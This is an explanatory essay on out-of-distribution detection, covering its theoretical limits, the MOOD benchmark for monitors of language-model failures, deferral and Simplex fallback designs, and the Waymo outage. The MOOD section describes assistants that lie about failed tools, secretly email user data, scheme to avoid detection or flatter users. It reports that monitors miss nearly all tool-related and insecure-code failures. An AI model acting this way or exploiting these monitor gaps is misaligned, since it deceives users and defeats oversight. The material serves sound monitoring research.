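Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input's features are, and maximum softmax probability measures how sure a classifier is of its label. Engineers use both as proxies for the probability that the input came from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that this mismatch limits every detector built on a classifier trained only on familiar data, and that a better scoring formula can't remove it.

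### Features that leave out the difference

Training does not push a classifier to learn features that don't help it tell its own classes apart. Researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. Much of what separates a cat from a truck also separates a dog from a truck, and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, even though the pictures clearly showed dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

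To see how much this problem affects larger networks trained on ImageNet, the researchers built an "oracle", a simple classifier that learns from labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the two in difficult collections such as ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes of object missing from the training data. The researchers call its remaining error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle could draw only a flat boundary through the space of features, and a curved one might do better. But a real detector has to set its boundary without any unfamiliar images to learn from.

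Even when a network's features contain the difference between familiar and new images, variation in other features can hide it. Suppose a network calculates 100 unrelated features, each following a standard bell curve on familiar images, and a new kind of image shifts one of them by 4 units. A detector that used only that feature, and accepted 95% of familiar images, would catch 98% of the new ones. Mahalanobis distance adds up the squares of all 100 features, so chance variation in the other 99 hides most of the shift. A detector that used this distance, and also accepted 95% of familiar images, would catch only about 29% of the new ones.

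The researchers found this effect in real networks. When they kept only the combinations of features that best separated ImageNet from one collection of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those combinations, and the combinations chosen for one collection didn't transfer to others. In one network, the 32 combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognising photographs of textures and wildlife as unfamiliar.

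### Ambiguous inputs and confident mistakes

Confidence scores have a different weakness in that they can be low even for familiar photographs, if those photographs have several correct labels. When a photograph of a desk shows a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, a good classifier should divide its confidence between them. ImageNet contains many such photographs, which count as familiar because the network trained on others from the same source. The researchers found that networks were much less certain about them than about other ImageNet photographs, and the scores barely separated them from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

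A classifier can also give high confidence to a kind of object it was never trained on. A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks with the same range of confidence as it had for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the dogs from the trucks.

Larger networks made this mistake too. Across 14 of them and three collections of unfamiliar photographs, a threshold on maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. Three other scores, including energy, accepted more than 60%.

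A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted as familiar about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions, although its training data contained no such pairs. This may do little harm, because the task is the same and the model might still judge the pairs correctly, whereas labelling a dog as a truck is always wrong.

### Outlier training, disagreement and scale

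Developers can train a classifier to be unsure about a set of sample outliers. When researchers did this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, it got better at detecting images from most unfamiliar datasets, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the sample outliers. The training also cut the network's accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of familiar objects that were corrupted or came from other datasets. A hospital that trains its model this way to handle a new scanner could therefore make it less accurate on that scanner's images.

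Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limit. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Disagreement between models can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs because it reflects epistemic uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects that this is still uncertainty about which known label is right. It argues that with unlimited familiar data, a model's parameters would become certain and the disagreement would vanish, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew. The objection is weaker for very flexible networks, because many different parameter settings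 can fit even unlimited familiar data equally well and still disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

Scale improves detection. On ImageNet-OOD, the four confidence-based scores accepted 77–82% of the unfamiliar images as familiar with a standard ResNet-50, but 45–56% with the largest network, which had trained on internet-scale data. Even with the largest network's features, the oracle had more than 5% error, and the best practical detector did worse. The researchers also found that detection improved sharply in networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, but those networks had trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

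### Why unfamiliar images can look more likely

By 2019, several groups had found that generative models sometimes gave higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, even though such models seem better suited to detection because they estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution.

One reason is that some of these models rely on how neighbouring pixels relate to each other rather than on what a picture shows. A plain picture is easy to predict pixel by pixel, whatever its subject. For example, a model might give each of 100 pixels a probability of 0.4 in a typical familiar photograph and 0.5 in a plain picture of something new. These probabilities multiply across the image, so the plain picture comes out about 5 billion times as likely as the photograph (1.25¹⁰⁰).

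A perfect generative model wouldn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is new are

P(new | x) / P(familiar | x) = [P(new) / P(familiar)] × [p(x | new) / p(x | familiar)]

and a model of familiar data estimates only the last term, p(x | familiar). Suppose familiar inputs are numbers that follow a standard bell curve around 0, and new ones follow the same curve around 2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, so its detector treats them as equally suspicious. But 2 is about seven times as likely under the new distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely.

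The perfect model's AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model with its peak far to the left ranks larger numbers as less likely and reaches 0.92, the best possible result. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a similar effect with real data. A statistical model of ImageNet features became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images as the researchers worsened its fit to the familiar ones.

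Likelihood also depends on details that may be irrelevant to the detection task. Suppose half of a training set shows dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half shows cats of 10 breeds. A model that learns how common each breed is will assign any particular dog a likelihood 100 times lower than any particular cat. If engineers want to detect animals that are neither dogs nor cats, this difference is useless, and a model of the two broad groups would work better.

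Judging whether an input is "typical", as T3 does for requests to a chatbot, requires a similar choice. A text exactly at the average of the safe texts looks unusual only because the detector measures distance from that average. If the detector instead takes the mean of the text's features, the same text looks normal. The training data doesn't determine which measurement matters, so someone has to decide.

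Newer generative models can fail too. Diffusion models create images by removing noise, and a detector can use the model's error in removing it as a score. One such detector, using a model trained on ImageNet, detected wildlife photographs from another collection fairly well but failed badly on textures, because the model could often restore noisy pictures of textures accurately despite never having trained on them.

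### What no detector can learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no detector can come close to the best possible error rate for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions if it learns only from familiar examples.

The difficulty is clearest when the distributions overlap. Suppose half of all familiar inputs fall in zone A and half in zone B, and 80% of the inputs in operation are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar inputs might all fall in A or all fall in B. The table gives the error rate of each possible rule.

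| Rule | If unfamiliar inputs fall in A | If unfamiliar inputs fall in B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything in A | 10% | 90% |
| Flag everything in B | 90% | 10% |
| Flag everything | 20% | 20% |
| Flag nothing | 80% | 80% |

The best rule has a 10% error rate in both cases, but it is a different rule in each. The training examples are identical in both, so a million more wouldn't help an engineer choose between the two rules.

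Fang and colleagues showed that many families of detectors have no guarantee of learning to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, even when the two never overlap. Their proof covers families with a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. Neural networks of a fixed size usually qualify. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a model can learn from enough examples. This guarantee doesn't extend to detection because any finite set of familiar examples leaves gaps, and the data don't show whether a gap contains familiar or unfamiliar inputs.

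The result assumes that a detector must succeed on every possible distribution of the data, that any input might be unfamiliar, and that there are infinitely many possible inputs. When familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, a standard neural network can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images of CIFAR-10's small size, so the exception helps little with a real training set.

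Engineers can avoid the impossibility result by narrowing what the detector has to handle. If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a *compatibility condition* holds. The condition requires that, for each familiar distribution, a single detector is nearly the best possible both on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. No such detector exists in the example with two zones, but one can exist when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different situations and not expect a universal one.

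### A weaker promise that more detectors can keep

Detectors do reasonably well on many tests, better than the proofs would suggest. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reduced this gap between theory and practice by changing the definition of learning.

Both *uniform* and *non-uniform* learnability require that a detector, given enough examples, come as close as the engineer likes to the best possible error rate. Under uniform learnability, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every distribution under consideration. Under non-uniform learnability, the number can depend on the distribution, and the detector keeps collecting examples until it has enough.

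The difference matters when there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and engineers know that every unfamiliar input is more than 1 unit from every familiar one. If the training examples are 2, 3 and 7, the detector can accept everything from 1 to 4 and from 6 to 8 without ever accepting an unfamiliar input. It may wrongly flag a familiar 5, but more examples will make such errors rarer.

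Engineers can't say in advance how many examples the detector will need, because the familiar inputs might lie in ten separate clusters or ten million. But they can test the detector on fresh examples of familiar inputs and stop adding training examples when it flags few enough. If they know the maximum width of the region containing familiar inputs, they can put an upper limit on the number of clusters and calculate a sufficient sample size from it.

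The table gives the results for several assumptions. A *convex* region has no dents or holes, so it contains every straight line between two of its points.

| What engineers know about the data | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| There is a gap of known size between them | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
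| They don't overlap, and one distribution's density changes gradually, within a known limit | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

A convex region isn't enough on its own because most of the familiar inputs might lie exactly on its edge. If they lie on a circle, for example, joining the training examples with straight lines gives a shape that misses almost all of the circle. Requiring the distribution to have a density rules this out, because no share of the inputs can then be concentrated on a curve.

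The result in the first row strengthens Fang and colleagues' negative result. If engineers know only that the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α), where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 25%.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data often has favourable properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. But engineers can't confirm a gap from familiar data alone. A gap between the original pictures may also disappear in a network's features, as it did for the cats and dogs. Even when a finite number of examples is enough, that number may be too large to be practical. If covering the familiar region takes only two examples in each dimension, 3,072 dimensions could take 2³⁰⁷² examples.

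### Testing monitors on failures they haven't seen

Similarly, guard models for language models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, may miss a kind of harm that their training examples don't contain. It is hard to measure how often this happens because developers train existing guard models on huge safety datasets and soon add any new failure that researchers publish.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own monitors on deliberately restricted data. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. Its main training set has 85,164 conversations, built from prompts in an existing collection. A language model wrote answers with different levels of harmful intent, and a second model scored the harm so that the researchers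 could label each conversation. They left out seven kinds of failure and tested the monitors on those:

- jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request, for example by writing it in a simple code
- deception about missing or failed tools, such as claiming to have created a playlist after receiving an error message
- hidden tool use, such as secretly emailing a user's data while checking whether 17 is a prime number
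- computer code with security flaws
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning contains a harmful plan and ways to avoid detection
- extreme sycophancy, or flattering users at the expense of the truth
- controlling advice that subtly pushes users towards harming themselves

The researchers used another language model to check whether the training set already contained these failures. It found possible matches in about 1% of the conversations or fewer for most kinds of failure, and in 7.8% for controlling advice, though the researchers attribute most matches to errors by the checking model. The failures were new to the monitors' safety training, but the underlying models' pretraining data may have included similar text.

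Each monitor scores conversations. The researchers set the threshold so that a monitor flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar, safe conversations, or about 22, and then measured its recall on unsafe conversations.

They combined the guard model with two detectors, one based on perplexity and one on Mahalanobis distance, by adding a weighted detector score to the guard's own. They chose the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations and reset the threshold to keep the 1% false positive rate. The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters.

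| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
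| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes the familiar kinds of failure. For the seven unseen kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Most of the gain was in jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy. The monitor with both detectors still missed at least 97% of the failures involving tools or insecure code.

The two detectors miss different cases. Perplexity averages over all the words of a conversation, so it works well on sycophancy, where flattering language runs through the whole answer. In a conversation about a failed tool, only a few words may be odd, and the average hides them. Mahalanobis distance helped most when the guard model's features were far from the line along which familiar safe and unsafe conversations lay.

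An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than one, with average recall of 37.1%, because its members nearly always agreed.

The gain from Mahalanobis distance depended heavily on which features the researchers used. The guard model's features for the last token gave an average recall of 44.8%, while five other choices gave 39.3% to 40.6%. Feng and colleagues compared these choices on the unseen failures. If they chose the last-token features based on that comparison, a developer who had no such failures to test on might get lower recall.

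### A larger model or more varied training?

Feng and colleagues found that adding detectors could help as much as using a model 20 times larger. In the Qwen2.5 family of open models, the 1.5-billion-parameter version had an average recall of 36.7% with both detectors, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard model alone.

The result doesn't hold for Gemma 2, one of the two model families the researchers tested. The 2-billion-parameter monitor reached 34.8% with both detectors, while the 9-billion-parameter guard reached 38.8% without any. Using both detectors raised recall by only 0.4 points on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, but the researchers suspect they trained that model with unsuitable settings.

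The obvious alternative is to train the guard model on more varied data. To test this, the researchers added some of the seven kinds of failure to its training data and measured recall on the others. Recall could improve partly because two kinds are similar, as training on hidden tool use naturally helps with failed tools. The researchers therefore compared a single guard model trained on six kinds with six guard models each trained on a different one of those kinds, counting a failure as caught if any of the six models flagged it. If the single model did better on the seventh kind, variety itself had probably helped.

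| Held-out failure | Original guard | Any of six guards | One guard trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

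The single model did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but not on the rest. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone, and the 1.9% result for insecure code supports that conclusion.

However, the comparison probably understates the value of variety. Each of the six guards could flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they might flag up to 6%, while the single model was limited to 1%. The single model also averaged 51.8% over the seven held-out kinds of failure, well above the 39.2% that the original guard reached with both detectors. Some of that advantage came from similar kinds of failure in the training data, but real developers could benefit from such similarities too. They could also use both methods together.

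### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

The 1% false positive rate applies only to safe conversations like those in the training data. To test unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, adding Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%, and adding both raised it to 97.8%.

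A detector of unfamiliar inputs separates the rows of the table below, but the developer wants to separate the columns.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | An ordinary question in English | A harmful answer like those in the training data |
| Unfamiliar | A joke in Swahili | A new kind of deception |

The detector did what its formula implies, since Swahili was absent from its training data. But a company that blocked every flagged conversation would have shut out nearly all Swahili speakers. Even a small share of such users would change the overall false positive rate. If 5% of safe conversations were as unfamiliar as these, the monitor with both detectors would flag

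0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 97.8% ≈ 5.8%

of all safe conversations, almost six times the intended rate.

Adding 20 of the harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defined "familiar" for the Mahalanobis detector cut the combined monitor's false positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%. Its average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. Developers can do the same with other groups of flagged conversations, once somebody has checked that they are harmless.

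MOOD contains no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the experiment doesn't show how the change affects them. The new examples make Swahili look more familiar to the detector, which could make it less likely to flag a dangerous answer in that language. The guard model would then have to recognise the harm. Its perfect record on the safe translations isn't evidence that it can, because a guard that labelled everything in Swahili safe would have the same record.

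### What an imperfect detector adds

A detector's score can be useful even though, as the criticisms show, it is not the probability that an input is new. Hofmann and colleagues' detector, for example, was useful for news summaries. A developer deciding whether to add a detector should compare how well the monitor works with and without the detector, at a false positive rate the company can accept.

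Based on MOOD's figures, if 1,000 unseen failures were split equally among the seven kinds, the Gemma 2 9B guard would catch about 313 and the version with both detectors about 392. Feng and colleagues argue that extra false alarms may be worth accepting if some of the additional failures caught would have been catastrophic.

But the net gain of 79 catches comes entirely from the four kinds of failure that the guard already caught fairly often. For failures involving tools and insecure code, the detectors together added almost nothing. A developer can't know in advance which group the next unseen failure will belong to, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that a conversation is safe.

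## What should a system do when an input is outside its limits?

A warning makes a system safer only if someone or something can respond to it in time. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Spoken warnings played in the cockpit and an instructor radioed commands to recover, but the pilot couldn't respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that an automatic system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

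A detector that flags an unfamiliar X-ray helps the patient only if a doctor then reads the X-ray. The table lists six possible responses to a warning and what each one requires.

| Response | Time | Staff | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | Almost none | None, unless the task still has to be done | The user is no worse off without an answer |
| Ask a person | Seconds to days | Enough for the busiest hour | The system can wait without causing harm |
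| Gather more information | Long enough for another look | None | The danger doesn't grow in the meantime |
| Slow down | Long enough to lose speed | None | Moving slowly is safer than moving normally |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | The switch must come while recovery is still possible | Engineers to build and check the controller beforehand | A condition the simpler controller can reach and maintain |
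| Stop | Long enough to come to rest | Sometimes a crew to retrieve the vehicle | A place where a stationary vehicle endangers nobody |

Stopping is usually possible for a delivery robot but not for an aeroplane in flight. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an aeroplane could fly in a safe circle instead, and that a spacecraft could enter a safe orbit. Declining to answer can also do harm. If someone asks a chatbot how to treat a burn, a refusal may leave them worse off.

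A system can combine several responses. For example, a car that has slowed down for a better look can ask a person or pull over if it still can't identify what is ahead. The textbook chapter *Safety* also recommends making actions reversible. An email assistant could save a doubtful message as a draft instead of sending it.

### When is deferring worth the cost?

Suppose a system can either act or defer, which means passing the decision to a person or another fallback. Let p be the probability that acting causes harm, C the cost of that harm, and D the cost of deferring. The expected cost of acting is p × C, so the system should act only if

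p × C < D, or equivalently p < D/C

This gives a value for the threshold t in Zhou and colleagues' refusal rule. D has to include the reviewer's time, the harm caused by the delay and the expected harm from the reviewer's own mistakes.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read X-rays. A wrong reading costs £10,000 on average and a doctor's review costs £50, so a doctor should review any reading whose estimated chance of error is above a threshold of 0.5%. If the estimate is 0.2%, the expected cost of accepting the reading is £20, and the hospital should accept it. If the estimate is 2%, the expected cost is £200, and a doctor should review it. If the doctors are busy and delays raise the cost of a review to £300, the threshold becomes 3%, and the hospital should accept both readings.

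The rule fails when p is wrong. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the model still estimates a 0.2% chance of error on the scanner's images but gets 10% of them wrong. Accepting a reading then costs £1,000 on average, 20 times as much as a review, but the rule still accepts them all.

A detector of unfamiliar images can override the estimate. Suppose it flags half of the new scanner's images and 5% of the familiar ones, and doctors review every flagged image. The table gives the average cost per X-ray.

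| Share of images from the new scanner | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £29.80 | £26.50 |
| 0.1% | £21.00 | £22.00 |

In the second row, unnecessary reviews of familiar images cost more than the detector saves. The hospital can't do this calculation in advance because it doesn't know how common unfamiliar images will be or how often the model will misread them.

### False alarms when failures are rare

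Suppose a company monitors one million chatbot conversations, of which 100 are unsafe. Its monitor catches 46% of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, roughly the rates the combined monitor achieved on MOOD.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe conversations | 46 | 54 |
| 999,900 safe conversations | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only about one alarm in 218 is real. If each takes five minutes to review, the company needs about 837 hours to find 46 unsafe conversations, and it still misses 54. If the million conversations all happen in one day, reviewing the alarms would take about 105 people a full day. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 22,000.

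The company could put a second, more expensive monitor between the first one and the reviewers. If the second monitor passes on 80% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, reviewers get about 37 real alarms and 500 false ones, so about one alarm in 15 is real. The 5% figure is plausible only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If both flag inputs because they are in Swahili, the second monitor will pass on most of the first one's false alarms about those inputs.

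### Relying on people

A reviewer who has just dismissed 200 false alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. People can also become careless about monitoring a system because it usually works, which is called *automation complacency*. The NTSB called the Tempe operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for having no adequate means of countering it.

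Even an attentive person needs time to take over. The alarm in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to prevent it. A car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres a second, so if a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the car travels about 100 metres in that time. Designers who rely on a driver therefore have to warn them at least that far ahead, or make the car keep itself safe until the driver is ready. Earlier warnings usually mean more false alarms, because many apparent hazards go away on their own.

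### The Simplex architecture

When a person has no time to respond, software can hand control to a simpler program. The Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s, has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the design is meant to limit what the learned controller can do, not to verify it.

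Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on a motorised arm that balances a pole upright. A small neural network was the high-performance controller, and a standard formula was the safe one. The monitor calculated an index of instability,

xᵀPx

where x lists the angles and speeds of the arm and pole. The researchers chose the matrix P so that the safe controller should be able to recover from any state with an index below 1. The system then works as follows:

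1. The neural network controls the arm while the index is below 1.
2. Every two milliseconds, the monitor recalculates the index and checks that the network's commands are arriving on time.
3. If the index reaches 1 or the commands are late, the monitor switches to the safe controller.
4. The safe controller brings the pole back towards balance.
5. The network takes over again only when the index falls below 0.1.

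For example, if a push raises the index from 0.3 to 1.02, the safe controller takes over and keeps control even as the index falls past 0.5. If the network could take back control as soon as the index fell below 1, the two controllers might keep switching back and forth.

The monitor has to switch before recovery becomes impossible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't crashed but can't avoid it. If the brakes can slow a car at a rate a, and the wall is a distance d away, the highest safe speed is

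v = √(2ad)

A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop before a wall 40 metres away if it is travelling at no more than 20 m/s. If it is travelling at 20 m/s and the monitor takes half a second to react, only 30 metres remain for braking, and the car hits the wall at 10 m/s.

This kind of monitor takes control away from the network once the network's commands bring the machine close to its limit, whatever the cause, so it doesn't have to recognise an unfamiliar input. But it needs accurate sensors and a correct description of how the machine moves.

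Nesti and colleagues also tested a rover in a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, its monitor used laser distance measurements to limit the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally to stop the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The safe controller didn't use the camera, because lighting can affect images and distances estimated from them are less accurate. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor limited the speed near the walls and the rover finished the course.

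These tests don't completely guarantee safety. The pendulum's monitor checked the current state instead of predicting the next one, so one very bad command could in theory have put the pole beyond recovery, though this never happened in the tests. The rover used reduced safety distances at its sides because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger distances would have caused many unnecessary stops.

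A safe backup controller can also be hard to verify in advance. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which software repeatedly simulates the recovery manoeuvre from the current state and checks that it ends safely. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the backup, so even a neural network can be used as the backup. Their approach still requires a definition of an unsafe state, which engineers lack for general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

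### When the cautious response causes trouble

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's customers, and traffic lights across the city went dark. The self-driving taxi company Waymo had prepared its cars for dark signals. They treat one as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go.

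Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo then suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

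After a public hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's county transport agency, SFCTA, reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

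Suppose 1,000 cars normally send 10 requests for help a minute, and 20 remote workers can each answer one a minute. If a power cut raises requests to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. A company that plans its staffing as if the cars will need help at different times can't cope with an event that affects them all at once.

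The deferral rule has the same weakness if D is fixed. One car that waits a few seconds for an answer hardly affects other people. When hundreds wait, each request lengthens the queue and each stationary car may block others, so D can become much larger than the designers assumed.

It is also doubtful that a car waiting in a traffic lane is in a safe state. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue. He says a car that pauses in an active lane while it waits for help arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than Waymo claims. He also speculates that lost wireless connections may have contributed to the jams. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked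 out cellular networks, but Waymo's explanation mentions only the surge in requests.

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked then during smaller outages. It began updating the whole fleet with information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. By the hearing, it had also increased training for its emergency hotline staff and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It declined to tell the city how many remote workers it had per car, how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether it could handle another surge.

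### Continual redesign

Waymo changed its system after the failure. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) argues that such redesign should never end and that engineers should look for problems before they cause harm. He treats safety as a control problem, in which the controller includes both the software and the people who build, operate and regulate the system. New kinds of input, budget cuts and staff reductions all disturb the system.

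Engineers detect anomalies and near misses, diagnose which parts of the system contributed, update the system, and then check it again before returning it to use. The National Academies call for a similar "outer loop" around any learning system that operates in an open world.

Near misses can be hard to recognise. Dietterich imagines a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian jumps out of the way, so the car's records show it kept the required distance. To count this as a near miss, the software must estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved, which requires a model of cause and effect.

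Repairs range from retraining one component to redesigning the whole system. Dietterich suggests software might safely make some small changes itself, such as marking a new hazard for the route planner to avoid. He also recommends keeping the design tools and process ready so engineers can resume work quickly when conditions change.

Retraining may fix only part of a problem. Dietterich describes an experiment called AdvSim, in which software changed the movements of simulated vehicles to make a self-driving system fail. Collisions rose by 376%. After retraining on these cases, the system still crashed in 17.7% of them.

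Each update can also introduce new failures or remove existing protections. Fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, made language models give harmful answers on other subjects. If Waymo's cars now ask for confirmation less often, they should cause fewer delays, but remote workers will have fewer chances to catch a mistake.

Frequent updates also leave less time to collect evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a new version fails on fewer than one trip in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 trips without a failure. If the fleet makes 10,000 trips a week and the company updates the software every week, it replaces each version after only a third of the trips needed. Engineers can rerun old tests on every version, but those tests may not cover a failure that the update introduces. They can also release an update to a few cars first, so that a new fault doesn't affect the whole fleet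 at once.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that in the Simplex architecture, engineers can change the high-performance controller without repeating the safety proof, because the proof doesn't depend on that controller. Engineers do have to repeat the proof if they change the brakes, the sensors or anything else it relies on.
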